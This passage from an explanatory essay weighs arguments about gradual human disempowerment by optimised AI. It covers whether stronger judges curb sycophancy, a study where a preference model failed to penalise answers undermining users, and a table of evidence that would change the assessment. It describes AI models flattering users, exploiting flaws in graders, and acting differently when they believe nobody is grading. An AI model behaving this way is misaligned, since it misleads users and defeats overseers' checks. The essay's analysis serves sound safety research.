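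The objection shows that the decline is not inevitable, but it somewhat understates what the two accounts say about resistance. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks they will be poorly directed and that countries that slow down will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither these accounts nor historical examples establish whether resistance would succeed against systems that no longer need people's work.

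### Could capable models judge the goal directly?

A language model can assess whether an answer is honest, which a count of clicks can't do. In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. He therefore thought that a long period of partial failure was unlikely, and that humanity would either keep control or lose it almost completely. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that he also expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, although his essay describes what failure would look like.

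Some evidence suggests that better judges help. OpenAI's primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that could undermine users' judgment, then sampled 32 answers to each. Selecting the answer that the judge scored highest barely changed how common such answers were. The judge's scores therefore didn't show the preference for them that users' ratings suggested.

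A judge can also apply the wrong standard. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) warns that when automated grading instructions treat validation as a form of support, training can amplify agreement with the user. If more capable models are better at working out what the judge rewards, they may exploit flaws that weaker models would miss. A judge that reads only the conversation also can't observe what happens to the user six months later.

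### Evidence that would change the assessment

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex new laws are. Other parts of the argument need different evidence.

| Claim | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
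| Stronger optimisation harms the goal | Users prefer newer assistants, but long trials find that their skills, beliefs or relationships get worse | Large, long trials find that people using newer assistants do as well or better |
| Training makes models follow the grader | The gap in the grader's favour persists in finished models and grows with more training | Safety training removes the gap, and models stay honest when they believe nobody is grading them |
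| Correction gets harder | Developers find slow, widespread harm but keep the profitable metric | Developers or regulators repeatedly reverse profitable changes that cause such harm |
| Institutions stop serving people as they need them less | Governments respond less to voters as AI pays for and does more of their work | AI does most work, yet voters still win policies that are costly to the firms that own it |

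Developers could start with the first row by keeping a random group of consenting users on an older assistant for a year, as platforms do with feeds. They could then compare what the two groups know, how well they work without help, and how their relationships are going. Like a feed holdout, this comparison would miss changes that affect both groups, such as an employer expecting less skill from everyone.
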